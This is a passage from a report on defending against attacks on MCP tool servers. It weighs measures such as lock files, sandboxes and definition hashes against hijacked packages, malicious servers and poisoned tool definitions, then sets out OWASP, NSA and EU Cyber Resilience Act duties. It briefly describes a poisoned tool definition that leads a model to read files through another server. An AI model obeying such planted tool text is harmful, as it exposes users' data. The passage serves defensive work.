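The table below assumes that each measure was in place before the attack. "Limits" means that the attack still happens but can reach or take less.

| Case | Lock file | Three-day cooldown | Sandbox | Narrow credentials | Approved-server list | Stored definition hash |
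|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Stops | Stops | Limits | Limits | No effect | No effect |
| postmark-mcp | Stops, if it names a clean version | Only delays | No effect | No effect | Depends on the reviewer | No effect |
| MIOU | No effect | No effect | Limits | Little effect | Depends on the reviewer | No effect |
| TanStack and Mistral releases | Stops | Stops | Limits | Limits | No effect | No effect |
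| Unsafe stdio configuration | No effect | No effect | Limits | Limits | Stops, if it fixes complete commands | No effect |
| Poisoned definition | No effect | No effect | Little effect | Limits | Depends on the reviewer | Stops, if the text changed after approval |
| Redirected remote server | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits | No effect | Stops, if the definitions changed too |

Lock files and cooldowns would have stopped the same two hijackings, so developers with a lock file gain little from a cooldown until they next update their dependencies. Neither measure helps with a server that was malicious from the start. The MIOU servers also came straight from GitHub, so a cooldown on npm or PyPI would not have applied to them.

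A reviewer could easily have approved postmark-mcp, but asking Postmark whether it had published a package on npm would have shown whether this one was official, and would have required no technical skill.

The unsafe stdio configuration involves no malicious release. Datadog, which sells security tools, points out that unintentionally insecure code is already in published packages, so no cooldown will block it. A lock file may keep the flawed version installed after a fix is available.

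A sandbox does little against a poisoned tool definition that gets the model to read files through another server. If a remote server is redirected to a new operator who leaves the tool definitions unchanged, narrow credentials are the developer's only protection. This is a good reason to give remote servers run by strangers as little access as possible.

### Who carries the duty

*A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025), from the software security nonprofit OWASP, is for organizations that use other people's servers. It covers sandboxing, finding servers safely, limiting permissions to the minimum needed, and human oversight. OWASP published a guide for server developers in February 2026. According to Cyber Compliance Watch, the second guide calls for cryptographic signatures to protect tool definitions. A signature can expose tampering by an outsider, but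 a malicious operator can also sign a poisoned definition.

The NSA likewise leaves most of the work to organizations that adopt MCP, because the protocol guarantees little. It advises them to choose maintained projects, put the code through their strictest review, and run servers locally when handling private data. Neither the NSA's advice nor OWASP's is binding.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act binds manufacturers, meaning those who supply software or connected devices on the EU market as part of a business, even free of charge. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties will apply from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's overview, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

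Manufacturers must already report any vulnerability in their product that attackers are exploiting, and any severe security incident. They must send an early warning to the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning of either, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report later. They must also inform affected users. An incident counts as severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code running in the product or on its users' systems, so a company that shipped a hijacked SDK inside its product would probably have to report it.

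From December 2027, manufacturers must also exercise "due diligence" when they build other people's components into their products. This explicitly includes free and open-source components that aren't supplied commercially, so a company can't excuse a flaw because a volunteer wrote the tool server. If the company finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the maintainer and fix the problem in its own product. If it has written a fix for the component, it must share that too.

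The article on due diligence doesn't require lock files, cooldowns or scanners. But manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities, including those in components, throughout a support period of at least five years, or less if people are expected to use the product for less time. A company that freezes its dependencies will therefore have to keep checking and updating them throughout that period.

To make these checks easier, the Act allows the European Commission to create voluntary programs for assessing the security of open-source software (Springlex, *Security attestation of free and open-source software*, 2024). Many companies that use the same SDK could then rely on one assessment.

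The Commission's non-binding guidance on the Act, published on 27 July 2026, clarifies when remote components are covered. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide, the Act can cover remote components that the product cannot work without. A tool server that users add to a host application themselves is harder to classify, because the due-diligence duty applies to components that the manufacturer has integrated.
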